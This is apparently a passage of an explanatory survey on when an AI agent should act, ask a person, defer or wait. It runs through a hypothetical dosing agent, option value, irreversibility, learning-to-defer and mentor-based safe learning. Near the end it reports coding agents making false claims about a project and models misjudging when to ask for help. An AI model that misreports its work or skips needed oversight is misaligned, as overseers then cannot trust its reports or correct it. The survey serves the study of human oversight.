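| Ask in the risky cases, act in the rest | 973 |
| Leave the dose alone in the risky cases, act in the rest | 990 |

Asking in the risky cases is much better than advising on everything, because the reviewer no longer spends time on safe proposals or rejects any of them. But doing nothing in those cases, as the shield does, is better still. With an error rate of 1 in 100, asking would be the best choice only if this reviewer caught more than about 98 percent of the errors.

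The agent's uncertainty alone is therefore a poor guide to when it should ask. Similarly, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a system should pass a decision to an expert when the model's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. A case that is hard for both the model and the expert may not be worth passing on.

### Do costlier failures favour autonomy?

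In the review inequality, a larger C always makes review more attractive. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in a model that compares an autonomous agent with a chat assistant, where heavy right tails, meaning a few very costly failures, "favor earlier agency".

Their agent succeeds with probability R_agent and the chat assistant with probability R_chat. The agent costs K more per task in time and interruptions, and a failure costs C in either case. The agent is better if

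R_agent ≥ R_chat + K/C

As the loss from a failure (C) grows, K/C shrinks towards zero. With R_chat at 0.60 and K at 0.4, the agent needs a success rate of 1.00 when C is 1 unit, but only 0.64 when C is 10. When C is 5,000, almost any success rate above 0.60 is enough.

The conclusion depends on the agent being more reliable. In Alpay and Alpay's simulation, the agent succeeds about 80 percent of the time and the chat assistant about 60 percent. As the penalty for failure rises, this advantage matters more, until it outweighs the agent's extra time. If the success rates were reversed, a higher penalty would favour the chat assistant. An agent that saved 0.4 units of time but succeeded 20 percentage points less often would be worth using only if the penalty for failure were less than 2 units.

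The dosing agent belongs to the reversed case. It causes a severe error once in 10,000 decisions when it acts alone, but only once in 200,000 with the reviewer. High stakes favour the arrangement that fails less often, so developers have to measure the failure rates first, preferably on high-stakes tasks. In the model, a failure is also equally harmful in both arrangements, although a person may notice a chat assistant's bad suggestion before acting on it.

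### What share of actions to leave unreviewed

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, ask what share a of an agent's actions should go unreviewed. If a review costs c and an unreviewed action causes h units of harm on average, the cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The number β describes how errors spread through later unreviewed actions. In one of the book's invented examples, a purchasing agent reads a manipulated web page and overpays for 40 orders before the monthly review.

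Setting the slope of T to zero gives the best share:

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

For β = 1.5, the book states that the best share is 0.78 when harm is a third of the review cost. The formula gives

(1 − 1/3) / (2 × 1.5 × 1/3) = 0.67

If harm is a third of the review cost, an organisation should review about a third of its agent's actions. The book recommends reviewing only a fifth, but leaving a share of 0.78 unreviewed requires harm to be 0.3 of the review cost. At β = 1.5, the formula implies that the agent should act without any review when harm is a quarter of the review cost or less. This contradicts the book's claim that full autonomy is never worthwhile in this model when errors spread.

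When the expected harm h is greater than the review cost c, the best share of decisions to leave unreviewed is zero. The dosing agent's expected harm of 0.5 units is greater than a review cost of 0.1, so a clinician should check every decision. The review inequality gives the same result. When errors don't spread (β = 0), the model reduces to that inequality with a perfect reviewer.

The model's main weakness is that it chooses how many actions to review but not which ones. Which actions to review mattered more for the dosing agent, because its errors were concentrated in 1 percent of decisions. Darapaneni and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has estimated the harm per action or β for a real agent, so the formula is more useful for seeing what affects the answer than for calculating it.

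### When nobody knows the costs

Developers often don't need an exact cost. For the dosing agent, with the same reviewer at 0.1 units, the best arrangement changes at only two values of C:

- Below about 1,580 units, the agent should act.
- Between about 1,580 and 170,000 units, it should advise.
- Above about 170,000 units, the clinician should leave the dose alone, because even the errors that get past review cost too much.

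A hospital that puts the cost of a severe error anywhere between 2,000 and 100,000 units can choose advising without settling the argument.

The effort of checking and the harm from a missed error are easier to compare in one unit, such as time. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewed drafts with nine items each. In its instructions, each check counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Checking a whole draft takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average when more than 27/600, or 4.5 percent, of drafts contain an error. The reviewer usually checked either every item or none, and switched between the two near that rate.

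People can also choose the threshold directly, as LookOut's users could. A threshold of p implies that a wrong action is p/(1 − p) times as bad as a right one is good, so someone who wants to be 99 percent sure treats an error as 99 times as bad. Choosing directly works less well for severe errors, because 99.9 and 99.98 percent feel almost the same, but the first implies that an error is about 1,000 times as bad and the second about 5,000. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors have made little use of the threshold model, partly because its answers seemed implausibly far from what doctors do.

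A coarser approach is to grade actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) does this for software security using five criteria: how severe the harm is, how easy the action is to undo, whether there is time for a review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence what the agent sees.

| Highest level allowed | Main conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act without supervision | Little harm, quick automatic undo, a reliable independent check and little exposure to attackers | Removing duplicate security alerts |
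| Act within preset limits | Too little time for review, but an easy undo or a reliable check | Blocking a suspicious source for a limited time |
| Act after approval | Serious harm or a difficult undo, and enough time for review | Merging code that controls logins |
| Advise only | No reliable check, with serious harm or exposure to attackers | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |

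Ghanem treats the ease of undoing an action as the most important criterion. Each organisation has to define "serious" and "easy" for itself, so using the scheme still requires thinking about consequences. But it forces people to consider time and attackers, which the formulas leave out.

### Probabilities that are too high

An agent that overestimates its own reliability will act when it should ask. Even a small overestimate matters for the dosing agent. If it were right with probability 0.9997 instead of 0.9999, it would lose half a unit per decision rather than gain half a unit. Agents that maximise value also tend to overestimate the value of the actions they choose, which makes their estimates especially suspect.

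Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested how six open models that process images and text choose between acting and asking. After a simulated robot failed at a task, the model could repair the fault it thought most likely or ask a person. A repair carried a penalty of 1 unit, plus 10 more if it was wrong, and a question carried a penalty of 3. The simulated person gave the right answer 80 percent of the time, no useful answer 15 percent and a wrong one 5 percent. With these numbers, a model should ask if its diagnosis is less than 58.8 percent likely to be right.

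The models did not follow this rule. Their stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right, and they asked about as often when the penalty for asking was four times as large. In a related test, moving the option "cannot be determined" from last to first cut refusals from at least 78 percent to at most 6 percent in three of six combinations of model and task. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated penalties. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

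A separate model that predicts errors does not always help either. Yu and colleagues trained one for a system that warns when a river gets too warm for salmon. A missed warm day counted as 100 times as bad as a review, so a person should check any "safe" prediction with more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The new model ranked errors slightly better than the system's own confidence did, but using it led to a higher loss, 0.567 against 0.416 units per day. It had only 1,195 examples for learning to recognise risks as small as 1 percent, and the dosing agent would have to recognise risks a hundred times smaller.

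Developers should also measure how often the agent asks while it is working. *DelegationBench* (2026) gave models 156 scenarios and found that every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action.

### Harm to people outside the decision

Whether the formulas give a fair result depends on whose losses they count. Horvitz uses the user's values, but the person who chooses the threshold may not be the one harmed by a mistake. If the hospital bears only 1,000 of the 5,000 units lost in a severe error, review at 0.1 units per decision is no longer worthwhile for it. The hospital would then let the agent act, although it and its patients together would be better off with review.

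Darapaneni and colleagues call such harm an externality of action and suggest the usual remedies, liability and regulation. Liability would make the hospital take all of the harm into account, but only if someone can trace it to the agent's action, which requires good records.

Even when every harm is counted, a large enough gain for one person can outweigh a serious harm to another who never agreed to the risk. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore requires permission, however large the benefit, and also limits the probability of a severe loss. If a hospital allowed severe errors in at most 1 percent of episodes, the dosing agent could not act alone, because severe errors then occur in 9.5 percent of episodes, but it could advise, which lowers the rate to 0.5 percent.

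### Decisions too fast for review

The loss from review includes any loss from delay. If waiting for a clinician halved the gain from each right dose change, the delay alone would reduce the gain by about 0.475 units per decision. This is above the 0.425 limit, so under the rule the agent would act alone, although its errors would be just as severe as before.

Ghanem proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions the agent may take immediately, and set limits on each. Someone then checks a sample of the actions taken. All of these actions should be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Any other action has to wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the agent must not take it.

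A hospital could let the dosing agent make small changes immediately when a patient's blood pressure drops suddenly, but require approval for large ones. The same arithmetic applies to small changes as a class, using the error rate and harms for that class. The clinician has time to work these out before the emergency, but has to set the limits without seeing the patient.

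## Irreversible actions: waiting, undoing and asking first

The rule for acting or asking weighs an action's likely gain against its likely harm, but leaves out time. An agent can often postpone an action until it knows more, and a person can sometimes undo it. Either possibility can change the best choice, even when the probabilities and stakes stay the same.

### The value of waiting

The argument for waiting comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as developing wild land, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Claude Henry did the same in a separate paper that year. Land that is preserved now can still be developed later, but development is permanent. If better information about the land's value is expected, preserving the land for now is worth more than a comparison of average benefits would suggest.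 Economists call this extra worth option value.

Suppose an irreversible action gains 10 units with probability 0.6 and loses 10 otherwise. If the agent waits one period, it loses 1 unit but learns which outcome the action would have, so it acts only if the action would produce a gain.

acting now: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

An agent that compared acting only with doing nothing would act, because 2 is more than 0, and would give up 3 units by doing so.

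Waiting avoids an average loss of 4 units but gives up 1. Economists use "option value" in two senses, as Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Arrow and Fisher use it for the value of learning (4 units), while investment theorists commonly use it for the net value of waiting (3 units).

The arithmetic is the same as for asking a perfect reviewer at 1 unit per question. Waiting is best when the action's chance of being right is between 0.1 and 0.9. Without the option to wait, the agent should act whenever that chance is above 0.5.

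Waiting helps only if the agent learns something. If the agent learns the truth during the delay with probability q, waiting is worth 1 + 4q units, so it is better than acting now only if q is above 0.25. For a dosing agent, an hour's delay may be worthwhile if a blood test is due, but much less so if no new measurement is coming.

Option value can also be small compared with the effects of other uncertainties. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty about the forests' future value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

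### When someone can undo the action

Now suppose that someone can undo the same action for 2 units before the loss falls.

acting now: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2

Acting is now slightly better than waiting. The agent is wrong just as often, but each mistake loses 2 units instead of 10. Acting first remains better as long as the loss from undoing a mistake is less than 2.5 units.

The undo also has to work reliably. If it fails one time in ten, acting is worth only 4.8 units and waiting is better again. The two options break even when the undo succeeds 95 percent of the time, and a mistake that nobody notices in time counts as a failure.

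By the same reasoning, the dosing agent should act alone rather than advise the reviewer who catches 95 percent of severe errors if a severe error loses less than about 1,580 units. An antidote that always worked and limited the total loss to 1,000 units would therefore make acting alone the best arrangement, even though the agent would make as many severe errors as it would without the antidote. The average return would be about 900 units per episode, compared with 845 for advising.

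Many actions can be taken to different degrees and partly undone. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, shows that this complicates the case for caution. When a choice is all or nothing and permanent, the prospect of learning more never favours acting sooner. But suppose the decision-maker can choose how much to do now and later undo any part of it at a fixed price per unit. Under some further assumptions, the prospect of better information then makes a large first step smaller but a small first step larger. If the price instead starts near zero and rises gradually, better information again favours a smaller first step.

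Whether an agent should make smaller dose changes today because it will know more tomorrow depends on how hard it is to reverse part of a change.

### When waiting does the damage

Delay can also have irreversible effects. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two kinds of irreversibility. A power company can't recover the money it spends on equipment to cut pollution, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to act early. Cost-benefit analysis that ignores either kind is biased, towards acting if it leaves out the unrecoverable spending and against acting if it leaves out the lasting pollution.

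In intensive care, doctors who wait for a test result can still decide to withhold a drug. But if the patient's blood pressure is dangerously low, the delay may permanently damage the kidneys. In the 10-unit example, suppose waiting also has a probability h of causing a permanent 10-unit loss. Waiting is then worth 5 − 10h units, and at h = 0.3 it is no better than taking the irreversible action at once.

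"When in doubt, do nothing" is therefore a safe rule only when the effects of doing nothing can be reversed. The imagined dosing agent scores leaving the dose unchanged as zero, which may be reasonable for a stable patient, but leaving it unchanged could be the severe error for a patient in shock.

### Heaven or Hell

The calculations so far assume that the agent will learn what an action does by waiting. Often it can learn this only by trying the action, and this fails when the first mistake is permanent.

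In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to Heaven, a state with high reward forever, and the other to Hell, a state with low reward forever. Nothing indicates in advance which is which. If the reward is 1 unit per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, an agent that chooses wrongly misses about 1,000 units in 1,000 steps and a million in a million steps. It knows after one step which action was right, but it can no longer leave Hell.

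*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds. In the first, action a keeps the agent where it is and gives a reward of 1 every time, while action b leads to a trap where the reward is zero forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't do well in both.

Researchers measure such failures by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy. An agent learns successfully if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Most proofs that an algorithm achieves this assume that the agent can recover from any error or that someone resets it regularly. Other proofs cover only how well the agent acts from its current position. An agent in Hell meets that standard because all its actions are equally bad. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes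 of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

One way to avoid irreversible mistakes is to let the agent ask a mentor, a person or trusted policy that shows it what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how few questions an agent can ask and still avoid catastrophe, which the paper defines as any irreparable harm.

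They score each step by the probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of getting through the whole task:

chance of no catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

For the dosing agent, this is the share of episodes without a severe error, about 90.5 percent.

The product is a much stricter standard than an average because small risks add up over a long task. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total risk beyond the mentor's to approach zero as the task gets longer.

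They first prove that this is impossible in general. In one example, each state is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe and which carries a small risk of catastrophe, at most 1 in 20,000. Asking the mentor about one section reveals nothing about the others. Over a million steps, an agent that asks about hardly any sections chooses wrongly half the time and has about a 1 in 270,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. The mentor knows the right action in every section and is certain to avoid it.

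An agent could ask once in every section with only 10,000 questions. But in the proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions, so any agent that asks less and less often will ask too few questions to cover every section.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor follows a policy simple enough to learn from examples. The agent then works as follows:

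1. A standard learning algorithm, trained on the mentor's earlier answers, proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent finds the most similar earlier state in its store of answers for which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If even that state is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

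The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. The total extra risk is at most the number of mistakes times the risk per mistake, and this product approaches zero.

This agent avoids catastrophe but doesn't try to earn reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, an irreparable mistake loses at most T units of reward over T steps. The agent's regret is therefore at most about T times its total extra risk, so the average regret per step approaches zero if that risk does.

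The final result is that regret grows no faster than

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)

up to a constant. Here n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The number of questions grows with the same power of T. Because the power is below 1, both the average regret and the share of steps with a question fall towards zero.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The mentor is always available and follows a fixed policy. The agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and d measures how complex that set is.
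- Advice carries over between similar states. If the agent does in one state what the mentor would do in another, the probabilities of what happens next change by at most L times the distance between the two states.
- The states are spread out to some degree, as measured by σ, and don't concentrate on a few difficult cases. A stricter limit on the set of policies can replace this condition.
- The agent sees the whole state and can measure perfectly how far it is from earlier ones.

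The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, and the agent never needs to see a reward. But a patient's records rarely contain the whole state, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is an unsolved problem.

### How slowly the questions fall

The guarantee also weakens quickly as states become more complex. The table leaves out all the constants and other factors.

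| Dimensions (n) | Power of T | Bound on questions in a million steps | Steps until the bound falls to one question in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | 10²² |
| 44 | 89/90 | 860,000 | 10⁹⁰ |

With ten dimensions, the agent might have to ask about more than half of one million decisions. The last row uses the number of measurements in the sepsis models that Ren and Liao tested. With that many dimensions, the agent might ask about 86 percent of the decisions.

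The bound on lost reward is even weaker because it includes the factor log T, which is about 14 for a million steps. With ten dimensions and the other factors set to 1, the bound exceeds 7 million units, but only a million are available, so the theorem provides no assurance at that length.

The number of questions needed to cover the space of possible states grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Placing a stored answer every 0.1 units takes about 10 answers along a line one unit long, 100 in a unit square and 10 billion in a ten-dimensional unit cube. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might visit only a small part of the space. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with past records so that it needs fewer questions, but they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

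### Planning for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that has many models of how the world might work and updates the probability of each as it learns. The agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case across those models.

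Suppose a dosing agent has three models with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and β is 0.95. It keeps the first two. A new dose is worth 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, while the usual dose is worth 0.6 in both. An agent that averaged over the models would try the new dose. The pessimistic agent compares the worst cases, 0.1 and 0.6, and chooses the usual dose.

Such an agent would never explore, so it sometimes lets a mentor act instead. It does this when the mentor might earn much more than the agent would in its own worst case, or when every available plan would earn zero in the worst case. In the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor to act falls to zero.

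The main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it. For any such event, one of the possible models matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then pays nothing ever again. As long as the event hasn't happened, no evidence can count against that model relative to the true one. If β is high enough to keep it in the set, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, and the agent picks another plan or asks. The chance of failure is at most

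(1 − β) / (the agent's initial probability for that model)

If the initial probability is one in a million, 99 percent assurance requires a β of 0.99999999. The agent would then have to plan for an enormous number of unlikely worlds. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody can compute this agent's choices except with very simple sets of models, and their results on reward and questions hold only as time goes to infinity. The safety theorem also covers only new kinds of event. Once an overdose has happened, whether the agent or the mentor caused it, the theorem no longer applies to further overdoses.

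### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. One of the hypotheses must be true. The agent takes an action only if the advisor would sometimes take it under every hypothesis that is still plausible. Otherwise it delegates the decision and learns from the advisor's choice.

This works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor is "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of choosing the best action. The agent can therefore safely try any action the advisor might take and learn which is best. It can eventually come close to the best possible policy, even if the advisor usually chooses badly among the safe actions.

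The bound on regret weakens as the number of hypotheses grows. Kosoy scales regret so that the most an agent can lose is 1, which means a bound of 1 or more guarantees nothing. With N hypotheses and a discount factor γ, the bound is proportional to N^1.5 × (1 − γ)^0.25. With 100 hypotheses, the first factor is 1,000, so the bound drops below 1 only when γ is within about 10⁻¹² of 1, which corresponds to a planning horizon of about a trillion steps. A realistic model of patients would need far more than 100 hypotheses.

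| | Plaut and colleagues | Cohen and Hutter | Kosoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent asks | The state is unfamiliar | The mentor might do much better than the agent's worst case | The action might be a trap |
| Long-run performance | Close to the mentor's | At least the mentor's | Close to the best possible |
| Main obstacle | Too many questions in complex states | Too much computation | A finite list of hypotheses must include the truth |

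### If no mentor is safe

All three results depend on the mentor being safe. Kosoy assumes this. The other two compare the agent with the mentor, so a dangerous mentor can produce a dangerous agent without violating either theorem.

Long tasks make the condition harder to meet. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of making an irreparable mistake at each decision has a 37 percent chance of making a million decisions without one. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

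A mentor's record may also come from situations unlike those in which the agent asks for help. Kosoy's condition applies to every state, including states that only the agent's actions would produce. A clinician may be very safe with patients whose treatment they planned, but not with a patient who has spent ten hours on an unusual sequence of doses chosen by the agent. If the agent waits until then to ask for help, the mentor's experience will be least relevant.

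Still, a mentor has an easier job than a reviewer in one respect. Cohen and Hutter note that people may fail to recognise that someone else's sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never choose it themselves. When an agent asks a mentor what to do, the mentor only has to act safely and doesn't have to find the flaw in the agent's plan.

### Learning which actions can be undone

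An agent that could tell which actions are reversible would need a mentor less, because it could try those actions freely and ask only about the rest. Research on safe exploration, including a 2017 paper by Eysenbach and colleagues, has long needed a way to measure reversibility. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes the field's aim as avoiding states that permanently stop the agent or damage its environment.

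The order of events provides a clue. A vase is always whole before it is broken, while a door is open before it is closed about as often as the reverse. Grinsztajn and colleagues turned this into a score in 2021, which *Learning to Undo* (2025) sets out. For two states that occur close together in recorded sequences, the score is

number of times the new state comes after the old one / number of times the two occur in either order

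A score near 1 suggests that the step from the old state to the new one is irreversible, and a score near 0.5 suggests that it is reversible. An action's score is the average over the states it may lead to. Nobody has to label the data, because the records already contain the order of the states. *Learning to Undo* uses such signals together with rollback, which returns the agent to an earlier state.

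The score measures the direction of a change but not its harm, so recovery from an illness could score close to 1, just as permanent kidney damage could. The score also depends on the policy that produced the records. If doctors never tried to reverse a change, it will look irreversible even if reversing it would be easy. A disaster that never happened in the records has no score. Plaut and colleagues also note that the 2021 method has no formal guarantee on regret.

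*When to Ask for Help* (2022) adds a person who resets the environment when the agent calls for help. The agent trains a classifier, a network that predicts whether a state is reversible, and calls when the predicted probability of reversibility falls below 0.5. After the reset, the agent receives labels for the states it has visited since the previous reset. Labeling them takes little effort because every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible. A binary search, which halves the remaining range with each check, can find that first state among 1,000 in about 10 checks.

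In the simulated tasks, "irreversible" meant that the agent had dropped an object off a table or a running robot had flipped over. A person can fix both, so the agent could learn from real examples of irreversible states. A hospital can't collect training data that way, although a software agent can practise on a copy of the files it will work on.

A cut-off of 0.5 is also far too low when mistakes are serious. In the 10-unit example, acting before knowing the truth was worthwhile only if the undo worked at least 95 percent of the time. An agent that used the classifier's prediction to decide whether to act would need a cut-off of at least 0.95, and predictions accurate enough to justify it.

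## When control should pass to a person during a long task

An agent that asks a mentor in every unfamiliar state may end up asking about most of its decisions, and few people have time for that. In a long task, the agent or its supervisor has to pick the moments when help is most useful. How useful help is depends on how good the person is at making the decision and on what would happen if the request came later.

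### Who is more likely to be right

The simplest form of deferral passes a case to a person when the model's confidence is low. Researchers call this rejection learning. It charges the same penalty for every handover, which makes sense only if the person is equally reliable in every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the person's own loss:

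total loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss]

Here s is 1 if the model defers a case and 0 if it decides the case itself. Madras and colleagues call this learning to defer, and proved that rejection learning is the special case in which the person's loss is constant.

One example is a model that detects skin cancer but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting these, the model should decide such cases itself, however unsure it is. But it should hand over even cases it is fairly sure about if the doctor knows that illness especially well.

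Suppose the dosing agent makes a severe error in 1 of 8,000 decisions for patients on a rare combination of drugs, and a clinician makes one in 1 of 6,000. For all other patients, the agent's rate is 1 in 10,000 and the clinician's is 1 in 50,000. Passing the rare cases to the clinician would add about 0.2 units of harm per decision, even though the agent is least reliable on them. Passing an ordinary case to the clinician would prevent 0.4 units of harm, which is worthwhile if the burden of asking is equivalent to 0.1 units.

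Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when all errors count equally. The model should defer if

probability that its best answer is right ≤ probability that the expert is right

To train a model that follows this rule, they add "defer" to its list of possible answers. Training rewards the model for choosing the correct answer and for choosing "defer" when the expert was right. If the expert is right with probability q, the ideal model scores each answer at its probability of being correct divided by 1 + q, and scores "defer" at q / (1 + q). If the best answer is 70 percent likely to be right and the expert is right 80 percent of the time, the answer scores 0.39 and "defer" scores 0.44, so the model defers. If the expert is right only 60 percent of the time, the scores are 0.44 and 0.38, so the model answers.

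Developers could instead train one model for the task and another to predict the expert's errors, then compare their confidence. But a small model trained this way wastes capacity on cases the expert would handle anyway. In 200 simulated datasets where the expert was good at one group of cases, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training. In a test with labels from real people, the combined system was 96.3 percent accurate with joint training and 95.1 percent with separate training. However, the jointly trained model passed 48 percent of the images to the person, compared with about 21 percent under separate training, so it used much more of the person's time.

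The guarantee for this training method assumes a model flexible enough to learn any rule. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), when the model is more limited, training with this loss or related ones can fail to find a perfect division of work between the model and an expert, even when one exists.

### Asking before the harm is visible

These methods consider each case separately. In a sequence, the best moment to defer may come several steps before anything looks wrong. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, therefore compare deferring now with deferring one step later. Their method defers if

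P[V(expert decides now) − c > V(agent decides now)] > τ

V is the expected return over the rest of the episode, c is the penalty for asking, and τ is a threshold that the designers choose. The method calculates both values assuming that the same mixture of agent and expert acts from the next step onwards. It gets the probability by drawing many plausible models of the patients from past records and counting how often deferring now is better. It works backwards from the last step because the value of waiting depends on whether the agent will defer later.

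In one simulated task, an agent passes through eight states in 15 steps. It earns 1 unit per step, except in one bad state, where it loses 5. The agent makes its mistakes in three earlier states, where it still earns 1 unit, but the mistakes make the bad state more likely. A version that looked only at the immediate reward asked for help in the bad state, when it was too late. The full method asked in the three earlier states.

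| Average return | Agent alone | Expert alone | Best single-case deferral | Sequential deferral | Share of steps deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-state task | −1.8 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV records, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV records, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 46% |

The agent and expert together can do better than the expert alone because the agent is better in some states. In the first HIV case, though, the two results are too close to tell apart clearly. Looking ahead helped least in the diabetes simulator, where insulin's effects appear quickly, and most where harm took longer to develop.

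Each expert was a policy, such as the treatment that HIV guidelines recommend, and the method assumed that the expert would always follow it. The experiments therefore don't show how well a clinician would do after taking over mid-treatment.

### Measuring missed help

A deferral rule can fail by making the agent ask for help too often or by not making it ask when it needs help. Needless questions are easy to count, but missed requests are harder to detect because when the agent acts alone, nobody finds out what it would have done with help.

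Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, define the missed-support rate as the share of cases where help would have materially improved the result but the agent acted alone. They proved that the way to ask least often, for a given missed-support rate, is to ask whenever the probability that help would improve the result is above some threshold. Since nobody knows this probability, their algorithm estimates it and adjusts the threshold during use:

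1. The agent produces its own answer, and a score between 0 and 1 estimates how likely help is to improve it.
2. If the score is at or above the threshold, the agent asks for help. If the score is below, it still asks with a small probability, such as 10 percent.
3. Whenever the agent asks, the algorithm compares the answers with and without help.
4. If help was useful in a case above the threshold, the threshold rises slightly. If it was useful in a random check below the threshold, the threshold falls much further.

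With a target rate of 20 percent and a typical step size of 0.05, a useful answer above the threshold raises it by 0.01, and a useful random check lowers it by 0.35. The second change is larger because each random check represents about ten similar cases that nobody checked. On average, the changes balance when the agent misses 20 percent of the cases where help would be useful. The algorithm can also use the comparisons to improve its scores.

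The guarantee makes no assumption about the data, but it is loose until there have been many cases in which help would have been useful. With the same settings, the bound is 69 percentage points above the target after 1,000 such cases and still about 20 points above it after 10,000. If help is useful to the dosing agent only when the agent is about to make a severe error, reaching 10,000 such cases would take about 100 million decisions.

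Kiyani and colleagues tested three language models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and competition maths. The models were poor at deciding when to ask for help. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for help on 65 percent of the maths problems, although help would have corrected its answer on only 4 percent. Qwen 2.5 7B asked for help in 23 percent of the medical cases, but did not ask in 71 percent of the cases where help would have corrected its diagnosis.

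When the algorithm learned its scores from the text of the request and its target was each model's own missed-support rate, it asked less often than the model in all 12 combinations of model and task. Using the model's stated confidence as the score was unreliable and sometimes made the algorithm ask more often than the model did by itself.

These models are older, and the help came from extra information, software tools or a stronger model, never from a person. The experiments also had correct answers or plans to compare the results against. In practice, somebody has to judge whether help improved the result, which can be difficult if the harm appears weeks later.

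### Do errors predict more errors?

A supervisor who sees one mistake has to decide whether to take over or treat it as an isolated slip. Taking over makes more sense if errors come in clusters. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, looked for clusters in two sets of recorded agent runs.

The first set contains 163 sessions in which coding agents worked on five software projects. Yan and colleagues counted invalid actions and false claims about the project as incidents. About five minutes into one session, an agent tried to open a script in the wrong folder. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen the code containing that step.

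They compared two statistical models. One predicted incidents from the circumstances, such as how long the session had lasted. The other was a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further ones:

current rate = baseline rate + Σ (effect of each past incident, fading with time)

Yan and colleagues fitted both models on 85 sessions and tested them on the other 78, which contained 52 incidents. The Hawkes model predicted their timing better, with a log-likelihood 10 units higher (90 percent interval 3 to 18). This is equivalent to a likelihood about 21 percent higher per incident.

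The second set contains 950 runs of the benchmark ODCV-Bench, with 9,017 scored decisions. Of these decisions, 270 contained a technical failure, such as a call to a tool that didn't exist. Using past failures again improved the predictions, by about 15 percent per failure.

Yan and colleagues describe both analyses as exploratory. Only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one incident, the labels are provisional, and the researchers had already tried other versions of the analysis on the same coding data. In an earlier test on 26 sessions, the gain in timing was small and could have been zero.

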